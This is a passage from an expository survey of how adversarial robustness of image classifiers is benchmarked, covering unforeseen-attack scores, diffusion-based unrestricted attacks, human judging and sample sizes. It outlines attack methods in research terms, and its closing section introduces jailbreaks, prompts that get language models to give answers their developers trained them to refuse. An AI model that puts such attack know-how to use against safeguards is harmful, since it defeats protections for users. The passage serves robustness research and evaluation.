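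Training on L_infinity and L_2 together took twice the computation of L_2 training and raised the best unforeseen score only from 50.7 to 50.9. Networks trained on one of the test attacks scored above 80 on that attack, so defences could still improve a lot. Some methods helped without adversarial training. AugMix, which mixes random alterations of each training image, raised an ordinary ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy.

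### Nineteen attacks and a simpler score

The 2023 version has nineteen attacks, of which Kaufmann and colleagues count eighteen as new. These include the JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor attacks from the earlier version. The additions include Wood, which overlays rings like those in timber; Glitch, which greys the picture and shifts its colours in horizontal bars; and Kaleidoscope, which covers the picture with coloured polygons.

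The new score, UA2, drops the reference networks. It is simply the average accuracy under eight core attacks (JPEG, elastic, Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope, Pixel, snow and Gabor), each at one medium size:

UA2 = (1/8) · Σ over attacks of accuracy(A, ε_A)

This is easier to read than mUAR, but it goes back to one fixed size per attack. The benchmark also defines low and high sizes, so a tester can check whether the defences rank the same at those sizes.

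The table shows six networks. The L_infinity column uses PGD at 4/255, and the last two columns recompute UA2 with one attack left out.

| Network | L_infinity | UA2 | Without Kaleidoscope | Without JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 15.3% | 27.7% | 25.1% | 29.6% |
| ViT-base, L_infinity training | 57.1% | 25.8% | 28.3% | 22.0% |
| ConvNeXt-base, L_infinity training | 58.0% | 22.3% | 25.2% | 20.0% |
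| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 0.0% | 19.2% | 19.6% | 21.9% |
| ResNet-50, L_2 training | 34.1% | 13.9% | 15.8% | 10.2% |
| ResNet-50, L_infinity training | 38.9% | 10.0% | 11.3% | 10.4% |

DINOv2, a general-purpose network trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, comes first without any adversarial training. But it drops to third if the Kaleidoscope attack is excluded. It keeps 46.2% accuracy on that attack, compared with 8.1% for ViT-base and 2.5% for ConvNeXt-base.

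The paper's advice to treat L_2 training as the stronger baseline rests on the ResNet-50 rows. L_2 training's advantage there comes entirely from the JPEG attack, under which the L_2-trained network has 39.7% accuracy and the L_infinity-trained one 6.9%. Across the other seven attacks, the L_infinity-trained network is 0.2 points ahead. The 2020 results, which cover a larger range of sizes, still favour L_2 training, but this table adds little to them.

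DINOv2's first place is also doubtful because its L_infinity accuracy under PGD barely changes with perturbation size (16.7% at 2/255 and 14.4% at 8/255), which is a sign of a weak attack. When Kaufmann and colleagues switched to the two self-adjusting PGD attacks from AutoAttack, DINOv2's accuracy fell to 0.0% at every size. The same switch lowered the accuracy of the L_infinity-trained ResNet-50 only from 38.9% to 33.8% at 4/255. Since all eight attacks in UA2 also rely on PGD, DINOv2's UA2 score may be far too high. ViT-base with L_infinity training is a safer choice for first place until someone runs stronger versions of the eight attacks.

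The attacked images mostly keep their labels. Human raters chose the right label for 95.4% of unaltered images and 91.2% of attacked ones. Glitch was the exception, at 80.2%, and raters marked 16.0% of its images as corrupted or ambiguous. Evaluators who use Glitch should lower its strength.

Some combinations of methods did well on a CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark. Adding PixMix, which blends training pictures with intricate patterns, to L_infinity training at 4/255 raised UA2 from 37.3% to 45.1%. More data helped at least as much. Networks trained on a very large set of generated images scored 51.5% with L_infinity training and 51.2% with L_2 training, so the choice of norm again made almost no difference.

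### Average, worst attack and union

With several attacks, there are at least three ways to get one number. For k attacks and n images:

average = (1/k) · Σ over attacks of accuracy(A)

worst attack = min over attacks of accuracy(A)

union = (1/n) · Σ over images of min over attacks of correct(image, A)

The average describes an attacker who picks a method at random. The worst-attack score describes one who picks a single method and uses it on every image, and the union describes one who can pick the best method for each image. The union can never exceed the worst-attack score, which can never exceed the average. Suppose two hypothetical defences face three attacks on the same five images:

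| Defence | Images lost to warping | Images lost to recolouring | Images lost to fog | Average | Worst attack | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 4 | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

A is more accurate against each attack separately, but B is more accurate against the union because all three attacks fool it on the same images. Accuracies per attack don't show this, so the tester has to keep the result for each image.

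Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, compared average and worst-attack scores for 16 CIFAR-10 defences. They ran nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, 180 in all. The types were L_1, L_2, L_infinity, recolouring, the pixel-shifting attack StAdv, elastic warping, two JPEG attacks and attacks with an LPIPS limit. They divided each accuracy by that of a ResNet-18 network trained on the same attack, acc*(A), to get a competitiveness ratio:

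average ratio = 100 × mean over attacks of accuracy(A) / acc*(A)

worst ratio = 100 × min over attacks of accuracy(A) / acc*(A)

The highest average ratio for any defence was 67.76, and the highest worst-case ratio was 3.30. So at least one attack reduced each defence's accuracy to 3.3% or less, well below the 10% that random guessing gets on CIFAR-10.

The two rankings also have different leaders. A network that learned to generate noise against L_1, L_2 and L_infinity attacks, with extra training data, has the best average, followed by a network trained against L_2 attacks with a million synthetic images. The top three by worst ratio are two networks that used perceptual adversarial training (one with an added penalty on unstable features) and one that used manifold regularisation. These three rank fourth to sixth by average and have the lowest clean accuracies of the 16, around 72%.

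Dai and colleagues also found that longer perceptual training raised the average ratio and lowered the worst one. Elastic attacks caused the fall, because the worst ratio improved for every other type of attack. A worst-attack score can therefore depend on one attack type, and possibly on one strength of that attack. The gap between first and third place on the worst ratio is 0.83, which is too small to rank defences whose accuracies are this close to zero.

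### How well L_p robustness predicts the rest

The few reversals in these benchmarks don't show that an L_p leaderboard is a bad guide in general. The largest test of this is *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which covers 706 networks, nearly all trained against L_infinity or L_2 changes. It reports each network's robust accuracy under the attack used in training and under six others. For L_infinity training on CIFAR-10, the others were L_infinity at 12/255, L_2 at 0.5, recolouring, StAdv and the two LPIPS-limited attacks (perceptual PGD and LPA).

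They report R², the share of the variation in one score that a linear fit to the other explains. For L_p attacks of a different size or norm, R² was above 0.7 in every setting, and it was higher for a different size than for a different norm. L_p robustness also predicted robustness to recolouring well, but it predicted robustness to the other three attacks poorly. For LPA and StAdv on the L_infinity-trained CIFAR-10 networks, R² was close to zero.

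Part of that last result may be a floor effect, since LPA fooled the L_infinity-trained networks of Laidlaw and colleagues on every image. If nearly all networks score close to zero, their scores vary too little for any L_p test to predict the differences.

The ImageNet results are the best evidence for the leaderboard. Among the 20 most robust networks, the rank correlation between L_infinity accuracy at 4/255 and average accuracy on the six other attacks is 0.91, calculated from the published table. The top two networks swap places over a difference of 0.2 points. No network moves more than five places, and the one in seventh place rises to third. Someone choosing among L_infinity-trained ImageNet networks would rarely pick a much worse one by following the standard ranking.

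On CIFAR-10, the picture depends on two networks. Li and colleagues list 20 well-known L_infinity defences, including these:

| Defence | L_infinity at 8/255 | Average of six other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 with diffusion-generated data | 70.7% | 35.8% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 69.5% | 46.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 with diffusion-generated data | 67.3% | 35.2% |
| Hypersphere embedding | 53.8% | 46.2% |
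| TRADES | 52.6% | 26.5% |

R² between the two columns is only 0.25 for all 20. It rises to 0.80 without adaptive smoothing, which mixes two networks, and hypersphere embedding, which makes a network's outputs depend on angles between features.

Among the remaining 18 networks, defences near the top can swap places even though the correlation is high. Each extra point of L_infinity accuracy goes with 0.41 extra points on the other attacks, and a network typically differs from this trend by about 1.5 points. If this scatter is roughly normal, two defences 10 points apart on the L_infinity test swap places on the other attacks about 3% of the time, and two defences 2 points apart swap about 35% of the time. R² is high because the 18 networks range from 43% to 71%, but neighbours on a leaderboard are often less than a point apart.

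R² also depends on which networks are in the pool. When Li and colleagues removed weaker networks from the L_infinity pool on CIFAR-10, R² fell for recolouring and for a different norm. The best published networks use more varied training methods and seem to follow the common line less closely. For L_2 training, removing weaker networks raised R² for most attacks, because the published networks followed a different line from those Li and colleagues had trained themselves.

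Hypersphere embedding's result should be checked before anyone relies on it. The method rises from 70th to third in the benchmark's overall ranking, which also covers corrupted and unfamiliar images, almost entirely because of its results on the six attacks. Li and colleagues checked their L_p attack against AutoAttack and found an average gap of only 0.16 points, but for the other attacks they used settings from earlier work, with one search method per attack. If hypersphere embedding weakens those searches, as Feature scattering's training setup weakened PGD, some of its 46.2% is not real robustness.

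The trend also suggests a limit to what L_p training can achieve. Extending the fitted line to a perfect L_infinity score predicts an average of only 52% on the six other attacks, for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This assumes the line stays straight, which is uncertain. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), a study of similar trends in clean accuracy, warns that the relationship can be highly non-linear if an adversary who knows the models chooses how the images change.

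### Choices that can reverse the order

An evaluator who combines several attacks into one score has to decide how much each attack counts. Li and colleagues average results over six attacks, four of which are not L_p attacks, so the non-L_p attacks have two thirds of the weight. They tested a network trained on the worst of four attacks (L_2, L_infinity, StAdv and recolouring), which averages 30.2% on the non-L_p attacks and 29.8% on the L_p attacks. An ordinary L_infinity-trained network averages 19.1% and 45.5%. The first network has the higher six-attack average, 30.0% to 27.9%, but if the two groups counted equally, the L_infinity-trained network would be ahead by 32.3% to 30.0%.

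Dividing by a reference accuracy adds another choice, because the sums in UAR and the ratios in MultiRobustBench treat strong attacks differently. Take one attack at two strengths, for which specially trained networks reach 80% and 10%:

| Defence | Weak setting | Strong setting | Ratio of sums | Average of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 2% | 74 / 90 = 82 | (90 + 20) / 2 = 55 |
| B | 56% | 8% | 64 / 90 = 71 | (70 + 80) / 2 = 75 |

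A scores higher on the ratio of sums because most of the points come from the weak setting. The average of ratios gives both settings equal weight, so B's 6-point lead on the strong setting outweighs A's 16-point lead on the weak one. Neither score is wrong, but a report should give the accuracies too.

Reference networks are also an imperfect way to set comparable strengths. If adversarial training works badly against an attack, the attack looks stronger than it is, and the calibration picks smaller sizes for it. Matching attacks by how often people still give the original label avoids this problem but costs money. Both methods still require testing at several strengths, because Kang and colleagues found that an L_2-trained network seemed to resist elastic attacks well at small sizes but did badly at large ones.

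The choice of attacks affects the ranking most, as the 2023 table shows. A set with three kinds of warping counts success against warping three times. To reduce this effect, an evaluator can group similar attacks before seeing any results, average within each group, and then average across the groups. It also helps to recompute the ranking with each attack left out in turn, which takes no extra attack runs. If first place changes, it is fair to conclude that the test did not separate the leading defences.

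Finally, the test attacks have to stay out of training. The network trained on the worst of four attacks had already been trained on StAdv and recolouring, so its score on them does not measure robustness to unforeseen attacks. Kang and colleagues advise against training on their six test attacks but encourage training on others. Kaufmann and colleagues went further and set aside their eleven extra attacks for tuning defences, so that nobody needs to tune on the core eight. Dai and colleagues instead list the share of test attacks that each defence was trained on, which was 8.84% for the defence with the best average score.

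Such rules get harder to enforce once a benchmark is public, because designers can keep whichever variant scores best without ever training on the test attacks. Holding back a few attacks until the defences are final would help. Attacks can also overfit. Croce and colleagues note that researchers tried many new attacks on the same few networks, released by Madry and colleagues, so some attacks may suit those networks in particular. Testing each attack on a variety of defences helps with this.

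To credit a defence with more than its L_p score would predict, Li and colleagues subtract the prediction of the fitted line:

extra robustness = accuracy on the other attacks − accuracy predicted from the L_p score

Hypersphere embedding gets +16.2 points and adaptive smoothing +9.4. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a newer benchmark that changes images gradually without an attacker, makes a similar adjustment for clean accuracy. In one family of networks, larger models did better on altered images, but the advantage disappeared after the adjustment. The adjusted figure helps identify promising training methods, but it is a poor basis for choosing a defence, because a network with low L_p accuracy can exceed the accuracy predicted for it and still do worse than its rivals on every attack.

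## Removing the bound and letting people judge

Every test described so far sets a numerical limit on the attacker, whether on pixel changes, image quality or the strength of a warp. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that real attackers rarely face such a limit. They usually need an image that still serves its purpose, but it doesn't have to pass for the original. To reflect this, a test can let attackers change whatever they like and have people judge what the resulting image shows.

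### What real attackers may change

Gilmer and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker is free to submit, and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

| Case | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given image, altered so that nobody can tell | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given image, altered in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
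| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks like a real input | Getting a banned person past face recognition while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain kind of content | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

L_p tests come closest to the first row, the only row without an example. Attackers may prefer a subtle change because it takes longer to discover or is easier to deny, but they can use a more obvious one if that fails. People who stream boxing matches illegally crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the result. An attacker who wants to fool a self-driving car, an example often used in papers on defences, could put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down instead of subtly altering it.

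To show what content-preserving attacks can do, Gilmer and colleagues attacked the MNIST network of Madry and colleagues, which was then the best defence against L_infinity changes of 0.3. They counted every pixel within two steps of a bright one as part of the digit, and let the attack change only the background. The network's accuracy fell to 0%, although the digits remained readable. Another attack, which needed no knowledge of the network, drew a line across the digit at a random angle and typically succeeded within six tries. Raising ε enough to cover these changes would not have helped, because the larger ball would also include images of other digits.

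Gilmer and colleagues also describe the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 93.68% clean accuracy, so this would take about 16 pictures on average. Defences that lower clean accuracy make the attack easier.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this. He argued that the right balance between clean and robust accuracy depends on how often attackers are present and whether they can find errors easily and repeat them. He also defended research on small perturbations as basic science. The paper's argument applies mainly to defences that claim to improve security, and it is based on scenarios its authors call sketches, not on a count of real attacks. It gives good reason to doubt that L_p limits describe real attackers, but doesn't show how defences would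 rank without those limits.

### Birds, bicycles and the right to abstain

A test with no limit on quality can't rank defences if every one of them fails. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, tried to design a task that a good defence could pass. They proposed a contest on telling birds from bicycles, with these rules:

1. A defender publishes a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". On a private set of ordinary pictures, it may abstain on up to 20% and must get the rest right.
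2. Attackers receive the trained network and all its code, and may submit any picture they like.
3. At least three people check each picture. It counts only if they all say that it definitely shows one of the two objects and definitely not the other. The object must be real, complete, unobstructed and large.
4. If the classifier confidently gives the wrong answer on a valid picture, the attacker has broken the defence. Abstaining on an attacker's picture is never an error.
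5. The first defence to survive for 90 days wins half of the prize money. The other half goes to attackers who break defences.

Allowing a classifier to abstain when it is uncertain about a picture is meant to counter the test set attack. The 20% limit prevents it from abstaining on every picture. Using two objects that people never confuse minimizes disputes about the correct label.

These rules give each defence a pass or a fail rather than a rank. A defence that fails on one picture in a million gets the same result as one that fails on half of them, if somebody finds that one picture. Survival time could separate the two, but it also depends on how hard attackers try, so a defence that nobody attacks would look strong.

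Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* invited researchers to begin with a warm-up against three fixed attacks. One changed pixels within an L_infinity limit, one changed pixels within an L_2 limit, and one rotated and shifted the pictures. The project's GitHub page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists each classifier's accuracy on the 80% of pictures where it was most confident. An ordinary network scored 1.6%, 4.0% and 92.2% on the three attacks. An entry based on TRADES scored 100%, 95.0% and 99.5% in January 2019, and another entry scored 100% on all three in December 2019.

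The page still describes the organisers as checking that last entry and preparing the full contest. The project's directory entry on Good First Issue, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists the last code change as September 2020. So it seems that the contest never opened and no defence faced the 90-day test.

A perfect warm-up score is weak evidence of robustness to unlimited attacks. Brown and colleagues wrote a defence that stopped both pixel attacks by adding random noise to the picture and reporting only the winning class. This hid the information the attacks relied on but did not make the network better at recognising birds.

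### A contest that people scored

A 2021 contest held with the computer vision conference CVPR collected human judgements, but it ranked attacks instead of defences. Chen, Mao and colleagues describe its three stages, each with 5,000 new ImageNet photographs, in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021). They report about a hundred teams, while the winners report 1,559 in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022).

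A formula scored the first two stages:

machine score = 100 × success rate × √(1 − min(FID, 200)/200) × √(1 − 2(LPIPS − 0.2))

FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the overall statistics of the original images with those of the attacked versions. Before scoring, the organisers raised LPIPS values below 0.2 to 0.2 and lowered those above 0.7 to 0.7, so an attack lost no points for a perceptual distance of 0.2 or less. An attack with 80% success, an FID of 38 and an LPIPS of 0.3 would score 100 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.894 = 64.4.

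People scored the final stage. Five of them compared each successful attack with its original. If most thought that the meaning had changed, the image scored zero. Otherwise it received the average of their five quality ratings, divided by 5:

human score = Σ over images that fooled the network of (1 if the meaning is unchanged, otherwise 0) × quality / 5

The published scale runs from 1 (best quality) to 5 (worst), but higher numbers produce a better score in the formula, so the organisers presumably reversed the scale when they added up the scores. The highest possible total was 5,000.

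| Team | Machine score, stage 1 | Machine score, stage 2 | Human score, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 81.98 | 74.93 | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | 42.40 | 57.32 | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 84.69 | 63.31 | 1,861 |
| Advers | 87.80 | 66.27 | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | 71.17 | 56.37 | 1,805 |

GoodAdv had by far the lowest machine score of the five in the first stage but came second with the human judges, while Advers fell from first to fourth. The switch to human judging may not account for all of these changes in rank, because the photographs changed at every stage and the target networks changed after the first.

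The winning attack, by AdvRandom, still used L_infinity limits. For each photograph, it raised the limit from 4/255 to 64/255 in steps of 2/255, stopping once the right label's probability fell below 1% on a set of test networks. Its final score implies that it fooled the target on about 78% of photographs, with an average quality of 2.85 out of 5. Advers allowed changes of up to 32/255 on every photograph and succeeded 95% of the time, but its average quality was only about 1.9. The norm helped AdvRandom avoid needless damage, although it did not define which images were valid.

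### How diffusion models produce adversarial images

Most recent unrestricted attacks use diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and can turn pure noise into a new picture by removing a little of the noise at a time. Many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, explain how to attack an existing photograph this way:

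1. Compress the photograph into a latent.
2. Run the noise removal in reverse, to find a noisy latent from which the model would rebuild nearly the same photograph.
3. Change the noisy latent slightly, remove the noise, and expand the result into a full picture.
4. Show the picture to a classifier and compute how to change the noisy latent so that the classifier's loss rises.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, keeping the noisy latent within a set distance of where it started.

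This is close to PGD and also projects back into a ball, but the ball is in latent space instead of pixel space. A small step there can change the colour of a wall or the shape of an animal. Jiang and colleagues found that even slight changes to the latent can alter what the picture shows.

The attacker's two aims also conflict, because an easy way to fool a classifier is to stop showing the object. Jiang and colleagues therefore first fine-tune the diffusion model on the photograph, so that it keeps rebuilding the same scene even from a perturbed latent, and then attack the classifier.

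Other attacks do not start from a photograph. AdvDiff generates a new picture of a chosen class and steers the noise removal towards a picture that the classifier gets wrong. L_p distance does not apply here, because there is no original to measure from.

### Whether the order of defences changes

Some defences use diffusion models too. Adversarial purification adds noise to an incoming picture and then removes it, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes as well. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025; not the MultiRobustBench group) compared four earlier purifiers under both L_infinity and diffusion attacks. In the table, "Averaged PGD" repeats each gradient calculation and averages the results, because a purifier's output varies randomly. The L_infinity limits are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

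| Purifier | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, averaged PGD | CIFAR-10, AdvDiff | ImageNet, averaged PGD | ImageNet, AdvDiff | ImageNet, DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 71.03% | 46.84% | 21.56% | 38.71% | 24.82% | 59.15% |
| Guided diffusion | 71.18% | 68.36% | 26.68% | 40.22% | 26.74% | 62.33% |
| Gradual noise schedule | 70.47% | 55.82% | 24.94% | 42.15% | 25.34% | 61.56% |
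| MimicDiffusion | 75.45% | 68.20% | 23.23% | 52.66% | 25.35% | 60.17% |

The order of the defences changes when the bound is removed. On ImageNet, MimicDiffusion leads the other three by at least 10.5 points under averaged PGD, but comes third under DiffAttack, which alters photographs through their latents. Guided diffusion comes first in all three diffusion tests. On CIFAR-10, MimicDiffusion beats the gradual schedule by 12.4 points under averaged PGD but trails it by 1.7 points under AdvDiff.

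But the new order is much less certain than the old one. Under AdvDiff on ImageNet, first and last place are less than two points apart, and a gap of up to about 1.7 points could be chance if each score came from 5,000 separate images. Under DiffAttack, clean accuracy explains much of the order. MimicDiffusion loses the least accuracy of the four, only 6.8 points, but it starts from the lowest clean accuracy, 66.92%. These results best support the conclusion that a large lead under L_infinity attacks can disappear under diffusion attacks. They don't establish that guided diffusion is now the best purifier.

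Dai and colleagues' own defence, which blurs the picture and then sharpens it with a diffusion model, beats all four under the diffusion attacks. It scores 34.0% under AdvDiff on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it scores 42.2% under AdvDiff and 65.5% under DiffAttack. Its lead under averaged PGD is less certain, because the blurring step blocks gradients and the attack followed them only through the rest of the defence.

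AdvDiff generated its pictures with the same diffusion models that the earlier purifiers use. Dai and colleagues attribute part of their defence's lead under AdvDiff to its use of a different model, but an attacker who knew about the defence could switch to that model. The accuracies also assume that every generated picture still shows the intended class.

The diffusion tests left out adversarially trained networks, on the grounds that they have a different threat model. The table therefore doesn't show whether purifiers or L_p-trained networks cope better with diffusion attacks. A study of human perception does show how one L_p-trained network fares.

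### Testing whether altered images pass as real

Papers on unrestricted attacks often claim that people can't see the changes. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, built a standard procedure for checking. It begins with a stricter definition than the one that Brown and colleagues used. Take an image x that has one correct label and that the model f classifies correctly. An altered version x′, made without an L_p limit on its pixels, is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

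1. The label that most people give is the same for x′ as for x.
2. The model gives x′ a different label, so f(x′) is wrong.
3. People rate x′ about as real as unaltered images: |average rating of x′ − average rating of x| ≤ Δ.

The third condition compares altered images with others from the same source, not with an ideal photograph. Old, blurry ImageNet pictures can look odd without any attack, so an altered picture must only look no odder than the unaltered ones. The definition requires an original image, so it excludes pictures made from scratch.

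Fazlija and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, at a base rate of £9 an hour for about 18 minutes. They used the site's filters to select fluent English speakers who reported normal colour vision, without advertising those requirements. Participants then went through these stages:

1. Read five colour-vision plates, with no mistakes allowed.
2. Pick the altered image in at least five of six pairs.
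3. Rate 50 real and 50 attacked images in random order, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").
4. Pass at least five of six attention checks hidden among the images. Three were obviously damaged pictures, and three contained written instructions to choose a particular answer.

Of 599 people invited across six studies, 346 provided usable ratings. The colour test probably excluded many people who were not paying attention, as well as those with poor colour vision.

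Fazlija and colleagues use an equivalence test, which requires evidence that an attack's images look real. An ordinary significance test would not provide this, because it might find no difference between real and attacked images just because the study was too small. The researchers set Δ to 0.2 rating points and run two one-sided tests, one for whether the gap in ratings is below +0.2 and one for whether it is above −0.2. An attack passes only if both tests succeed at the 5% level.

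Suppose the average gap is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.06. The gap is then 2.5 standard errors below the upper limit and 4.2 above the lower one. Both distances exceed the required 1.64 or so, so the attack passes. A gap of 0.15 with the same standard error is only 0.8 standard errors below the upper limit, so the attack fails even though the measured gap is within the margin. The actual analysis also accounts for different people rating different images.

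The studies covered three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models. All six targeted a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet against L_infinity changes of 4/255. The studies used 2,966 photographs that the network had classified correctly.

| Attack | Method | Participants | Fooled the network | Rating, attacked | Rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 74 | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
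| cAdv | Colour | 61 | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 61 | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 50 | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 50 | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 50 | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

No attack passed, and even AdvPP, the most convincing, had a gap more than five times the margin. The attack that fooled the network most often was also the easiest for people to spot. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that using a robust network may have forced the attacks to change the images more than in earlier papers.

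Despite this result, the attacks can still be valid for measuring robust accuracy, since a visibly altered image can keep its label. Participants judged whether each picture looked altered but did not name the object in it, so their ratings don't show whether the label still applies. ACA's pictures may not have kept their labels, because they often resemble the originals only vaguely. A tester would need to ask people what those pictures show before counting the 42.8% as errors.

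Cheaper substitutes for human raters did poorly. The language model GPT-4o can rate a full set of images for about $5, while a study with people costs about £215. It marked 89% to 95% of the images from four attacks as altered, but only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's. A combination of eight automated quality scores ranked Natural Color Fool first, although people found it the least convincing attack. The best single score, TOPIQ, rarely correlated above 0.3 with human ratings of individual images.

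### How many labels a five-point gap needs

To compare defences, people need to judge whether each attacked image still shows its original class. The number of labels depends mostly on the number of images. Suppose defence A has a robust accuracy of 50% and defence B has 45%, and a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each defence faces different photographs, the number for each is roughly:

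n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

Attacking the same photographs against both defences needs fewer. Let D be the share of photographs on which exactly one defence survives. Then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − 0.05²) / 0.05²

If D is 25%, n is about 780. The totals in the table are the number of photographs multiplied by two, for the two defences, and by the number of judges per image.

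| Design | Photographs per defence | Labels with three judges | Labels with five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different photographs | 1,560 | 9,360 | 15,600 |
| Same photographs, D = 25% | 780 | 4,680 | 7,800 |
| Same photographs, D = 15% | 460 | 2,760 | 4,600 |

A reasonable plan is therefore 780 photographs with five judges, or 7,800 labels. A SCOOTER study yields 5,000 ratings for about £215, or 4.3 pence each. At that rate, the labels would cost roughly £335. Making the images may well cost more, since a diffusion attack runs a large generator many times for each image.

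Adding photographs usually helps more than adding judges, because extra judges don't reduce the uncertainty from having too few photographs. If each judge independently makes a mistake on 10% of images, a majority of three is wrong on 2.8% and a majority of five on 0.9%. Neither error rate matters much when two defences differ by five points, unless the mistakes favour one of them.

These numbers are for one attack. Testing with three generators triples the number of labels needed, and detecting a two-point gap takes about six times as many photographs as detecting a five-point gap.

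### Objections to human judging, and replies

Anyone can rerun an L_p test on the same images and get nearly the same answer, but a new panel of people may judge differently. In the SCOOTER studies, the average rating of real photographs ranged from 0.59 to 1.03, a spread more than twice the margin of 0.2. The average was lowest among people who also saw AdvPP's subtle changes, perhaps because these made them suspicious of all the images. Scores from separate studies are therefore hard to compare.

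Mixing images from all the defences in one session mostly avoids this problem, because the same people then judge each defence under the same conditions. Publishing the evidence also helps. Brown and colleagues planned to release every submitted image with each judge's answer, and Fazlija and colleagues released their images with more than 34,000 ratings.

Dependence on the generator is harder to fix. The same ResNet-50 withstood 92% of AdvPP's attempts but 8% of Natural Color Fool's. DiffPure kept 59% accuracy under one diffusion attack on ImageNet and 25% under another. New attacks in an L_p test search the same ball, so their results can converge on one true value. Without a bound, each generator explores a different set of pictures, so a defence's success against one is weak evidence that it will withstand another.

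The practical answer is to use several generators, including at least one that none of the defences rely on, to adapt each attack to each defence, and to report the results separately. The bird-or-bicycle contest would have gone further by letting attackers use any method. That is closer to real security, but makes it harder to test two defences equally thoroughly.

Judges also disagree, and the rule for settling disagreements can affect the ranking. Suppose 70% of people see a bird in a picture. A majority of five judges would label it a bird 84% of the time, but a unanimous vote for "bird" would occur only 34% of the time with three judges and 17% with five. Requiring unanimity keeps ambiguous pictures from counting as errors, which is fair to the classifier. But it also excludes more failures for a defence whose attacked images tend to be ambiguous, as they often are for very robust networks.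 A tester can apply both rules to the same labels to see whether the ranking changes.

### Language models have no agreed ball

Researchers who test language models face these problems without an L_p benchmark. A common attack is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker can write any text, and researchers have no agreed measure of a small change, since adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

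Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the problems adversarial ML now studies in language models are less clearly defined than small image perturbations, and harder to solve and to evaluate. Three people can usually agree on whether a picture shows a bird or a bicycle, so it is clear whether a classifier's answer is right. Judges scoring a jailbreak have to decide whether a long answer is harmful, and reasonable people may disagree about that.
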